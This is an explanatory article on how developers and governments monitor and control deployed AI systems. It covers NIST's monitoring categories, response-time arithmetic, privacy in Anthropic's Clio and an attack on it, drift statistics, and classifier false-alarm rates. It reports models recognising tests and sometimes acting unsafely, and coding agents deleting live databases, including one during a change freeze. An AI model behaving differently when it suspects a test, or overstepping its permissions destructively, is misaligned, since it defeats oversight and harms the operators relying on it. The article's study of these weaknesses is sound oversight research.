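# Real-time monitoring and control of deployed AI systems by developers and governments

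## What it means to monitor and control an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system in use means measuring what it does once people have started to rely on it. Control adds the ability to intervene, for example by blocking an answer, cutting off a user or shutting down the service. The companies that build AI systems and the businesses that buy from them each do some of this, and a few governments now require parts of it by law. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts. At that scale, a fault that testers missed can reach thousands of users on its first day.

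### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A model is the trained program. A system is the model plus everything people need to use it and any safeguards the company has added. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how others define the two terms. They found the definitions inconsistent, and proposed that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and an architecture, while a system also has other components, including an interface. In the Safety Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

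The distinction between a model and the system built around it matters because a company can change a system's filters or standing instructions without retraining the model, and because blame can be divided the same way. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault because their components had caused a model made by someone else to produce the obscene output.

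The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product or an organisation. One company can do both, but often several are involved. In April 2026, the small software firm PocketOS lost its database to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a code environment. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor supplied the coding agent, PocketOS was using it, and the cloud provider Railway held the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reproduces, divides the roles differently. Its term "provider" covers both a company that develops a model and one that sells a finished system under its own name. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model can therefore be a provider in EU law without having trained a model.

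How much of a model's use anyone can see or stop depends on where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and people reach it through an app or a website. The developer can then record or refuse every request. The developer may also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. A shop's customer-service chatbot often works like this. The developer sees the text that passes through the API, while the shop sees the customers and what they do next, so each sees only part of how the system is used.

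The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model without the developer. The developer then has no traffic to monitor and no way to recall the copies.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Monitoring examines an AI system in actual use, for as long as that use continues. Developers also test their models before release, with fixed sets of questions and with people whose job is to provoke bad behaviour, but these tests measure a system under conditions the tester chose. Audits happen at intervals, when someone, preferably an outsider, compares a system or a company's practices with a standard.

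The distinction between monitoring and auditing is unsettled. A participant at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 asked what the difference was, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) lists the question as open. A workable answer is that an audit assesses a system as it was when the auditor examined it, whereas monitoring can produce findings while there is still time to act on them.

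One reason to take such readings is that the same system can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so it may later fail a test it once passed. Tests often miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about nine times in ten, and a service that handles a million conversations a day will then produce it about 100 times a day.

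Real use also differs from test conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what an advanced model can do depends on the context, the wording of the request, the model's tools and the other software it works with. Nobody can test all those combinations in advance. Performance in tests before release therefore does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem the Safety Report calls the "evaluation gap".

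Another problem is that some models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The study scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript looks more test-like to the model than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

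Models can recognise tests when asked to, but it is harder to establish whether they do so unprompted and behave better when they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of the company's alignment evaluations. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that runs from chat to robot control, found signs of suspicion in 19% of the hazardous single-turn episodes in which the model's reasoning was visible, and in 6% where the model controlled a robot step by step. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with suspicion were unsafe, against 39% of those without, and the other two open-weight models differed in the same direction. If that holds generally, tests make models look safer than they are. But the benchmark found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model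 reasoned that it was in a simulated test, that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour, and that it was probably expected to pour the liquid anyway, which it did. Test recognition is therefore a reason for caution about test results, though the size of its effect is still unknown. Monitoring would be justified even without it, because models' outputs vary and people use them in unforeseen ways.

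### What NIST counts as monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to define what monitoring covers. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. It excludes measurements of the wider world, such as how fast businesses adopt AI.

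Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, attended respectively by 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (The document gives the total as over 250, though these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, alongside excerpts from a reading list that had grown to 87 papers. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes and shared documents and are near-verbatim at best. The findings show what practitioners talk about and can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

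It has six categories. The examples here apply each of them to an imaginary bank's customer-service chatbot.

| Category | NIST's guiding question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The bank checks weekly whether the chatbot still quotes the right overdraft fee. |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Engineers track response times and outages. |
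| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Researchers ask customers whether they understood the answer and knew that a machine wrote it. |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A program flags attempts to extract other customers' data. |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A lawyer checks that the chatbot gives the disclosures that banking law demands. |
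| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | The bank compares whether one group of customers ends up with worse loans than another. |

Of the six, human factors took up a larger share of workshop participants' remarks than of the literature, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean researchers have neglected human factors. The document also lists obstacles, including privacy and the pace of new releases.

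The definition is very broad. It covers both a yearly customer survey and a filter that inspects every answer before the customer sees it. It doesn't specify how fast monitoring must be or require anyone to act on the measurements. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another wanted to know who could act if monitoring found something.

### Oversight as a loop

Those two questions are where monitoring turns into control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) treats monitoring and intervention together under the heading of control, and counts the ability to intervene while an agent is running among the urgent research problems. Monitoring and control can be broken into five steps.

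1. Record: the system stores what happened, such as the user's request, the answer and any command that an agent issued.
2. Detect: a person or a program picks out the records that point to a problem. The program is often a classifier, which sorts activity into categories such as acceptable and suspect.
3. Decide: someone with authority, or a rule that they wrote beforehand, settles whether to intervene and how.
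4. Act: the company blocks the request, suspends the account, changes the system or switches it off.
5. Check: someone confirms that the intervention worked and did no damage of its own. If it failed, the loop starts again.

Each step takes time. Meanwhile the harm has a clock too. The harm window is the time between the start of a problem and the point at which nobody can prevent its harm any longer. Oversight happens in real time, in the sense that matters for safety, when

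time to record + time to detect + time to decide + time to act < harm window.

The left-hand side is the response time. Both the response time and the window are measured from when the problem starts, which may be long before the first alarm. The sum excludes checking because a successful intervention has already taken effect by then. If the check shows that the intervention failed, another full pass has to fit into the time left in the window.

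A hypothetical chatbot answers health questions in 40,000 conversations a day. After an update, one conversation in 500 recommends a dose of a food supplement that damages the liver after four weeks of daily use. This advice reaches 80 people a day, and the harm window for the earliest of them is 28 days. The company stores each day's conversations overnight, and reviewers read a random 200 of them, finding an average of 0.4 bad answers a day. If they need five such answers to notice a pattern, detection takes 12.5 days. Recording takes another day, deciding takes two and acting takes one, so the response time is 16.5 days, well inside the window.

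The margin depends almost entirely on the reviewers. If the company cuts their sample to 80 conversations a day, finding five bad answers takes about 31 days, the total passes 35 days, and the earliest users are already ill. In the act step, correcting the chatbot protects future users, but by day 16 about 1,300 people already have the bad advice, and only a warning that reaches them will help. The company can warn them only if its records show who they are.

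The other invented case is a coding agent with permission to change a company's live database. It misreads a task and issues a command that deletes everything, including the backups, which sit in the same account. The deletion takes two seconds, so that is the harm window. Recording the command takes a tenth of a second, and a classifier takes one second to flag it. The engineer on call takes five minutes to review the alert and decide what to do, and revoking the agent's access takes another ten seconds. The response time is a little over five minutes, roughly 150 times as long as the harm window. Replacing the engineer with an automatic rule cuts it to about 11 seconds, which is still too slow.

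Responding faster would not be enough in this case, so the company has to change the setup. It can take away the agent's permission to delete. It can put the classifier in front of the database, so that a dangerous command is checked before it runs, though this adds a second's delay and causes some false alarms. Or it can have the database keep deleted data for three days before erasing it, so that an engineer who takes five minutes can still act in time.

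Real agents have failed in much this way. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Fortune (2025), citing the user's own posts, reported that in July 2025 an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. Whatever form the freeze took, it did not keep the command from reaching the data, and an instruction that an agent can disregard does not work as an automatic stop.

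Some failures develop on a timescale between seconds and weeks. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. A response within minutes would have limited the harm, but a weekly review would have been useless, so "real time" has no fixed length. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases how strong detection should be on three factors: the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it. It lists deleting data as an irreversible action, along with making payments and sending messages.

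Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring agents is still worthwhile when harms happen fast, because barriers work only against failures that somebody predicted. In the database example, a rule that blocks delete commands would not stop an agent from overwriting every row with blanks, and an engineer who never thought of that would not have written a rule against it. Monitoring would at least detect the blank rows, though perhaps too late to save the data. A backup that the agent cannot reach would save the data, even if nobody had guessed what the agent would do.

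## Where information about AI in use comes from, and who holds it

No single organisation has a full record of how people use AI. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Different organisations usually hold each kind. For example, a cloud company can count the requests it handles for a bank without knowing that one of them led the bank to refuse a customer a loan, and the customer may not know that the bank used a model.

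### Integration, use and consequences

Integration information covers which businesses build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they rely on it. The host, the company whose computers run the model, has the best figures. The host may be the developer or a cloud provider. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral's model Mistral Large on its Azure servers. Governments and researchers mostly have only surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's questions to businesses, and estimates of web traffic.

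Hosts keep these figures to themselves partly because a breakdown by industry would show competitors which industries have no sellers yet. But Stein and Dunlop point out in *Safe beyond sale* (2024) that other industries routinely share such data. For example, the UK's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes it for economic research. With similar figures for AI, a regulator could learn, before a model fails, that half of a country's water companies depend on it.

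Information about application use is more personal, since it includes what people ask, what the system answers, which tools it uses and what users complain about. The company that provides the application receives all of this. The host processes the same text, although its customers often expect it not to read it. Outsiders seldom see any of this information, so they can miss patterns that span several companies. For example, if many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, an applicant wrongly rejected at one firm may be rejected at the next because of the same error.

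Incidents and wider effects mostly happen where no AI company is recording. A hospital knows about an injury, and a labour statistician may notice that a type of job is disappearing. Companies have counts of the requests they refused and the accounts they closed, but Stein and colleagues warn that requiring them to report these counts could reward companies that detect less misuse, and could help attackers. Public databases of AI incidents draw on public channels, and Rao and colleagues report that a participant at the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, and affected people can sometimes report harms themselves.

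Stein and colleagues want these kinds of information linked because each is hard to interpret alone. Suppose hospitals report 12 wrong doses from one app and three from another. If the first app handled 600,000 requests and the second 10,000, the first had one reported error per 50,000 requests and the second had about one per 3,300. The second app's rate of reported errors is 15 times higher, even though it had fewer reports. Calculating these rates requires combining the hospitals' error reports with the host's request totals.

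### One request from a hospital

Suppose a doctor uses a hospital app to draft a discharge letter. The app's vendor adds its own instructions to the request and sends it to a cloud host, which runs a model that another company developed. The draft lists the wrong dose of a blood thinner. The doctor misses the mistake and signs the letter, and nine days later the patient is back in hospital.

| Party | What it knows | What it lacks |
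|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The patient's history, the signed letter and the readmission | The model version behind the draft, and whether other hospitals have had the same error |
| Software vendor | The request, its own instructions, the draft and the hospital's identity | What happened to the patient |
| Cloud host | The model version, the time, the vendor's account and the text passing through its machines | The patient's outcome, and perhaps permission to read the text |
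| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, and any faults that other customers have reported | The request, the draft and the patient's outcome |

The developer is probably best placed to work out why the model gets doses wrong, but it is the last to hear about the errors. Rao and colleagues quote Bommasani and colleagues' finding that developers do not know how their model is used unless a deployer monitors its use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. A developer that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does, receives the text but still doesn't learn about the readmission.

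Suppose that 40 hospitals use the app and each has one such readmission in a month. To each hospital, this looks like one bad letter that a doctor should have caught. The vendor has all 40 drafts but no reason to pick them out from thousands. Someone would need both the drafts and the readmission records to see the pattern.

Activity logs are difficult to share. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, note that the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. The hospital's report therefore has to go through the vendor to reach the developer, perhaps with a lawyer reviewing it at each stage, and each handover delays the response. It would help a little if the app printed a reference number on each draft, because the hospital could then direct the vendor to the right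 record without sending the patient's file.

### How Clio summarises private conversations

A developer that does hold conversations may have millions, many of them private. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in its users' conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly the following sequence.

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.
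2. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its language, and writes a short description of what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
3. Another program converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups, sometimes thousands of them.
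4. Clio discards every group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
6. A further check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse on a map.

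Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In one, a player asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews were online. The description of the conversation still included the game and the matches. The conversation's group was titled "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", and the broadest heading above it was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", which is too general to identify the player or to give an analyst much information about the conversation.

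Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. To test its accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. It did so for 84% of a second set about harmful or unethical topics.

Anthropic also tested privacy, using a model to grade how easily someone could identify a person or a small group, such as a 15-person business, from a text. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the descriptions. None of the final group summaries failed the test. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but Anthropic was testing its own system with its own model, and no attacker tried to extract information.

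In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They placed artificial medical conversations, which served as targets, among real conversations from WildChat. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories they extracted with confidence were almost always right. Fewer targets were vulnerable when Clio analysed more conversations at once. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

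The experiment shows that several layers of protection can fail together, though not that anyone's data has leaked from the live service. Such failures matter more as more people see the results. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic reported that outside testers could not identify any users. They reply that the audit did not consider attacks by the researchers given access, or by people they know. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

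A stronger kind of protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system publishes. In its simplest form, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any possible result *R*,

P(result *R* from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result *R* from *D′*).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including someone's records can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely, so a reader can infer very little about that person from the result. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were difficult to apply to Clio's rich written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) presents a method for summarising conversations that provides one. One drawback is that the summaries lose detail, because the method extracts only keywords that several conversations share.

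Clio's design involves the same trade-off. In 2024 it did not support analysis by geography. This protects users, but Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request figures including use by region. Step 4 can also remove what a safety team needs to find. If only one user sought help with a terrible crime, the conversation would not form a group, so Clio would discard it.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Clio's privacy results therefore don't apply to its use for enforcement, where users have the most to lose from a mistake. As a safeguard, Anthropic does not penalise accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's groups alone. In one case, staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single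 conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

Even without any privacy protection, Clio would have data only from conversations, so it could show that many people ask for help with medical letters but not which patients went back to hospital.

### Identifiers and logs for agents

Information about agents takes different forms, because much of what they do happens on other people's websites and computers. An agent identifier is a label that shows websites and people that they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it. An activity log records the agent's actions, such as the commands it issued and the tools it used. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should support standards for these identifiers and logs, and should work with developers to understand agents' behaviour early.

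Suppose someone reserves 5,000 seats at a theatre overnight and pays for none of them. Without agent identifiers, the reservations appear to come from thousands of separate visitors. Identifiers would let the theatre's staff trace them to one company's agent, block it and call its developer. The developer could then check its logs to find out whether a user ordered the reservations or the agent got stuck repeating a task.

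Rao and colleagues say that identifiers are not yet standardised or mature, and a label is little use against somebody who wants to hide. Chan and colleagues, whom they cite, note that users can easily remove watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text as AI-generated. South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0, a standard way for people to authorise software to act for them online, with credentials specific to agents. A website could then refuse any agent without them, but it would still have to recognise an agent posing as a person.

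These records also create a privacy risk. A log detailed enough to explain what went wrong will contain details of a person's affairs. An identifier may reveal nothing about a user by itself, but Chan and colleagues warn that someone could work out who the user is by combining it with the times and details of the agent's activities, such as those in an incident report.

Logs can also be incomplete when several agents work on different computers, because communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at the same instant, as Biswas points out in a work that Rao and colleagues cite. Small gaps may not matter in an investigation of a week-long fraud, but they matter a good deal if an agent deletes a database in nine seconds and investigators need to know which command came first.

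### Use that developers or employers cannot see

Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no data from their requests. Anthropic excludes organisations with such "Zero Retention" agreements from Clio, including its safety investigations. In principle a filter can still check each request as it passes through, but the developer cannot later search past requests for patterns the filter missed. The customer can keep its own logs.

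Staff who use personal accounts create the reverse problem. If the hospital's doctor finds the official app slow and pastes the patient's notes into a chatbot at home, the chatbot's developer has the text and the hospital has no record of it. The developer may not know that the user is a doctor. A participant at the NIST workshops described the difficulty as "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices.

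When an AI system runs on an isolated network, one with no internet connection, the developer receives no information about how the system is used. The network's operator can still monitor the system, but it needs the tools and expertise to do so without the developer's help. Participants at the NIST workshops asked how to do this securely, and Rao and colleagues list it as an open difficulty.

The use of open-weight models is partly visible, depending on who runs them. When a business runs one on rented cloud servers, the cloud company processes the requests and could count them. A government could ask that company for totals, but it has no comparable source for home computers. When thousands of people run copies on their own machines, Stein and colleagues expect that collecting information on any scale would be difficult.

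These gaps are systematic. Organisations with secrets to protect have good reasons to choose isolated networks or contracts without data retention, and people who want to avoid a developer's safeguards have a reason to run their own models. The best-documented use is ordinary consumer chat. Tamkin and colleagues' results on Claude, for instance, cover only its free and individual paid services, so they provide little evidence of how hospitals or banks use it.

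### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Filling the gaps would mean recording more of what people do, and some of them have good reasons to object. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and political opinions, and they may not ask about a protest if they suspect that an official may read the question. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, say that government scanning of consumers' chats limits political freedom, especially as politics becomes more authoritarian. Some companies already scan conversations to find state-backed hackers. Stein and Dunlop write that an extreme version of this might resemble the much-criticised proposal to scan WhatsApp messages through users' devices.

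One reply is that governments mostly need totals. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments request information that is nearly all counts or general descriptions, such as the number of requests from each industry or the minutes a model was unavailable. The exception is chat logs, which they suggest companies anonymise and share only with users' consent. This answers much of the objection to collecting statistics, but a total can still expose a small community without naming anyone in it, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. It also offers little protection to people under investigation, because a company needs data about a particular account to decide whether to close it.

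People who agree to share their conversations may not be typical users. WildChat collected a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models. When Tamkin and colleagues compared that collection with Claude's traffic, they found that WildChat had many more requests to write prompts for image generators. Some of the difference may come from the services themselves, but a regulator who relied on volunteers could easily get a distorted picture of how people use AI.

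Another protection is to keep records for a short time and let few people read them. Deleting records keeps them from governments, but also from investigators. A company that deletes conversations after two weeks also cannot warn the people who received dangerous medical advice if it discovers the problem after three. The retention period should therefore depend on how long a harm takes to appear, which suggests keeping some records for months and others very briefly.

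Requiring a court order would make officials justify a search to a judge before they read a particular person's conversations. This is a real obstacle to mass scanning only where courts are independent. Courts can also order a company to preserve records it would otherwise delete, so the company may be unable to keep a promise to delete them. The requirement also does not settle what a company should do on its own initiative when a user seems about to hurt someone. The harm could happen before a court issues an order, but calling the police without one could send them to the home of a novelist writing a murder scene.

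Stein and Dunlop mention a narrower approach, which would restrict usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. There are good reasons for this restriction. A company that gives an agent access to its live database can reasonably be expected to keep a full log of what the agent does there, and most of that log will concern the company's own systems. An equally full log of someone's conversations about an illness is much harder to justify. However, the approach would miss a lone user who plans a crime in an ordinary chat, and developers already scan such chats to find people like that.

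## How developers detect problems while a system runs

A company that keeps good records still has to find the few that point to a problem. It can look for changes in the overall pattern of use, compare a system's answers with those of other systems, or run a classifier over each conversation and pass the suspect ones to a reviewer. Rao and colleagues describe validated monitoring methods as being at an early stage, and they list how to balance automated and human checks as an open question.

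### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results a poorer guide. An energy company might test its chatbot mainly on questions about bills, for example, and find six months later that many customers are asking about debt. One measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of traffic in each category with the share that an earlier period would lead the company to expect:

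PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share).

Σ means adding up the results for all categories, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 70% of the energy company's test questions were about bills, 20% about tariffs and 10% about debt, and the shares among real customers' questions are now 50%, 30% and 20%.

- Bills: (0.50 − 0.70) × ln(0.50 ÷ 0.70) = 0.067
- Tariffs: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.041
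- Debt: (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.069

The total is about 0.18. Every category that changes adds to the total, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so a fall in one category cannot cancel a rise in another. Debt's share moved by only half as many percentage points as that of bills, but debt adds slightly more to the total because its share doubled.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb for interpreting the result. A value below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and above 0.2 a significant one. By that rule, the energy company has seen only a minor change, even though the share of its customers asking a chatbot about debts they may be unable to pay is twice what was expected. The bands are a convention and don't reflect which category matters most.

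Some quantities, such as the length of a conversation, have no natural categories, so an analyst has to create them. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) divides the earlier data at its quantiles into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of observations, then counts the later data in each bin. It also measures whether the relationships between quantities have changed. For example, a lender's customers might have the same spread of ages and ask for the same spread of loan sizes as last year, so that both indexes are zero, even though the largest loans have moved from the oldest customers to the youngest. Comparing the correlation between age and loan size in the two years would reveal this change.

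Drift statistics take little effort to produce because they use totals, so nobody has to read private conversations or know the right answer to any question. But a high value shows only that something has changed. The rise in debt questions could follow a cold winter and be harmless. A value of zero does not guarantee safety either. If an update makes the chatbot quote the wrong tariff while customers keep asking the same questions, an index of their questions will not change. The company could also apply the index to the answers, for instance to the share of requests that the chatbot refuses, but this could still miss wrong prices, which may look much like right ones.

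The index also barely changes when rare events become more common. If harmful requests rise tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, they add only about 0.0002 to it. With small samples, the index can rise even when nothing has changed. For three categories like these and only 50 conversations from each period, chance alone produces an average value not far below 0.1. An analyst therefore has to wait for enough traffic, so drift statistics are better suited to problems that build up over weeks than to sudden ones, such as an agent deleting a database.

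### Comparing a system with other systems

A second system can check an individual answer from the first. If two doctors give opposite readings of the same scan, one of them is wrong, and the scan is probably worth a closer look. Researchers at Stanford University have applied this idea to software that searches CT scans for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull).

Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Most monitoring of these tools still consists of reviewing a small number of old scans that radiologists have labelled by hand. Researchers have faster ways to estimate a model's confidence, but nearly all of them require its parameters, training data or intermediate results, and hospitals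 get none of these when they buy a commercial product.

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs only the final answer of the bleed-detection product it checks. The team trained five image-recognition models of differing designs to answer the same yes-or-no question as the product, whether there is a bleed. They used up to 18,370 public CT studies, each the set of images from one examination. The five models process each new scan alongside the product, and the monitor reports how many of them agree with the product. Under rules the team set with advice from radiologists, the monitor warns the radiologist when the product reports a bleed and most of the five models disagree, or when it reports no bleed and all five disagree.

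The team tested this on 2,919 CT studies from its own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. It monitored an FDA-cleared product and an open-source model. The FDA-cleared product was wrong in 592 cases, or about 20%. It was wrong in 138 of 1,617 cases (8.5%) when all five models agreed with it, and in 454 of 1,302 (35%) when at least one disagreed. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but it missed nearly a quarter of the product's errors.

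These 138 cases mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. The study's totals add up only if it sorted the cases by what the product reported. If so, 117 of them were real bleeds that the product and all five models missed. Fang and colleagues worry that full agreement in such cases could give doctors false confidence.

How much the monitor helps depends on how common bleeds are. At the Stanford team's institution, about 35% of in-patient scans and about 7% of emergency-unit scans showed a bleed. The team therefore resampled its cases to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show one, and assumed that a radiologist who rechecked a scan after a warning always read it correctly. The gains below are relative increases in accuracy, and a false alarm is a recheck of a scan the product had read correctly.

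| Scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain | False alarms | Product reports no bleed: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% follows from the study's counts. The product found about 60% of the bleeds and wrongly reported one in about 4% of the clear scans. Among 1,000 scans of which 50 show a bleed, it would find about 30 and raise about 36 false reports. More than half of its bleed reports would therefore be wrong, and a second opinion on them would help a great deal. Its reports of no bleed would already be right 98% of the time. Among those, radiologists would recheck three or four correctly read scans for every error they fixed, which Fang and colleagues consider a poor tradeoff. A hospital could reasonably disagree, because a missed bleed can kill and rechecking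 a scan takes minutes.

The monitor also has to suit its setting. More training data generally helped, up to about 10,000 studies, and four or five models were enough. But in the 5% setting, large models did worse when trained on the full public collection than on a quarter of it, probably because about 41% of the scans in that collection showed a bleed and the models had adapted to that high rate. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement from month to month, because a sudden fall might reveal drift after a change in scanners or patients. They didn't test this, and all their results come from a collected set of scans, not from doctors using the monitor at work.

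Stanford HAI wants policymakers to consider requiring vendors of healthcare AI to monitor their products after release. The Stanford design would suit some of those products better than others, because it needs a question with a yes-or-no answer and labelled examples for each new task. Two chatbots can give equally good advice in different words, and two agents can reach the same result by different routes, so disagreement between them may be a very weak sign of error.

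### Classifiers and the arithmetic of rare events

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can look for signs of particular harms. To detect attempts at fraud, for example, the developer trains a classifier on examples that people have labeled fraudulent or innocent, then runs it on live conversations. The classifier has to be small and fast because it checks so many conversations. It passes anything suspicious to a larger model, which can consider the whole conversation, and people handle the cases that the larger model cannot dismiss.

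Monitoring uses several stages because even an accurate classifier can produce too many false alarms for people to review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service handles a billion conversations a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or 10,000 a day. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 9,900 harmful conversations and 999,990 harmless ones each day, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take about 84,000 hours, or a full working day for about 10,500 reviewers.

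The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. A classifier that caught every harmful conversation would still be right only about 1% of the time. If the developer instead cut false alarms to one harmless conversation in 100,000, about half of the flags would be right.

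Such a low rate of false alarms is hard to achieve with a program that must use little enough computing power to check everything. A second stage can be slower and more thorough because it checks only the flagged conversations, about a thousandth of the traffic. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 9,405 true flags and about 10,000 false ones remain. About 48% of the remaining flags are then correct, and roughly 200 reviewers can handle them. The second stage also discards 495 harmful conversations that the first had caught, bringing the total missed to 595 of the 10,000.

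This calculation assumes that the second stage clears 99% of the harmless conversations that the first stage wrongly flagged. A test on ordinary conversations could not establish that rate, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. The vocabulary in a novelist's poisoning scene may trigger the first classifier, and a second classifier that also depends on vocabulary will keep the flag. If the second stage keeps 30% of the false flags instead of 1%, most of the benefit disappears.

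| Arrangement | True flags a day | False flags a day | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
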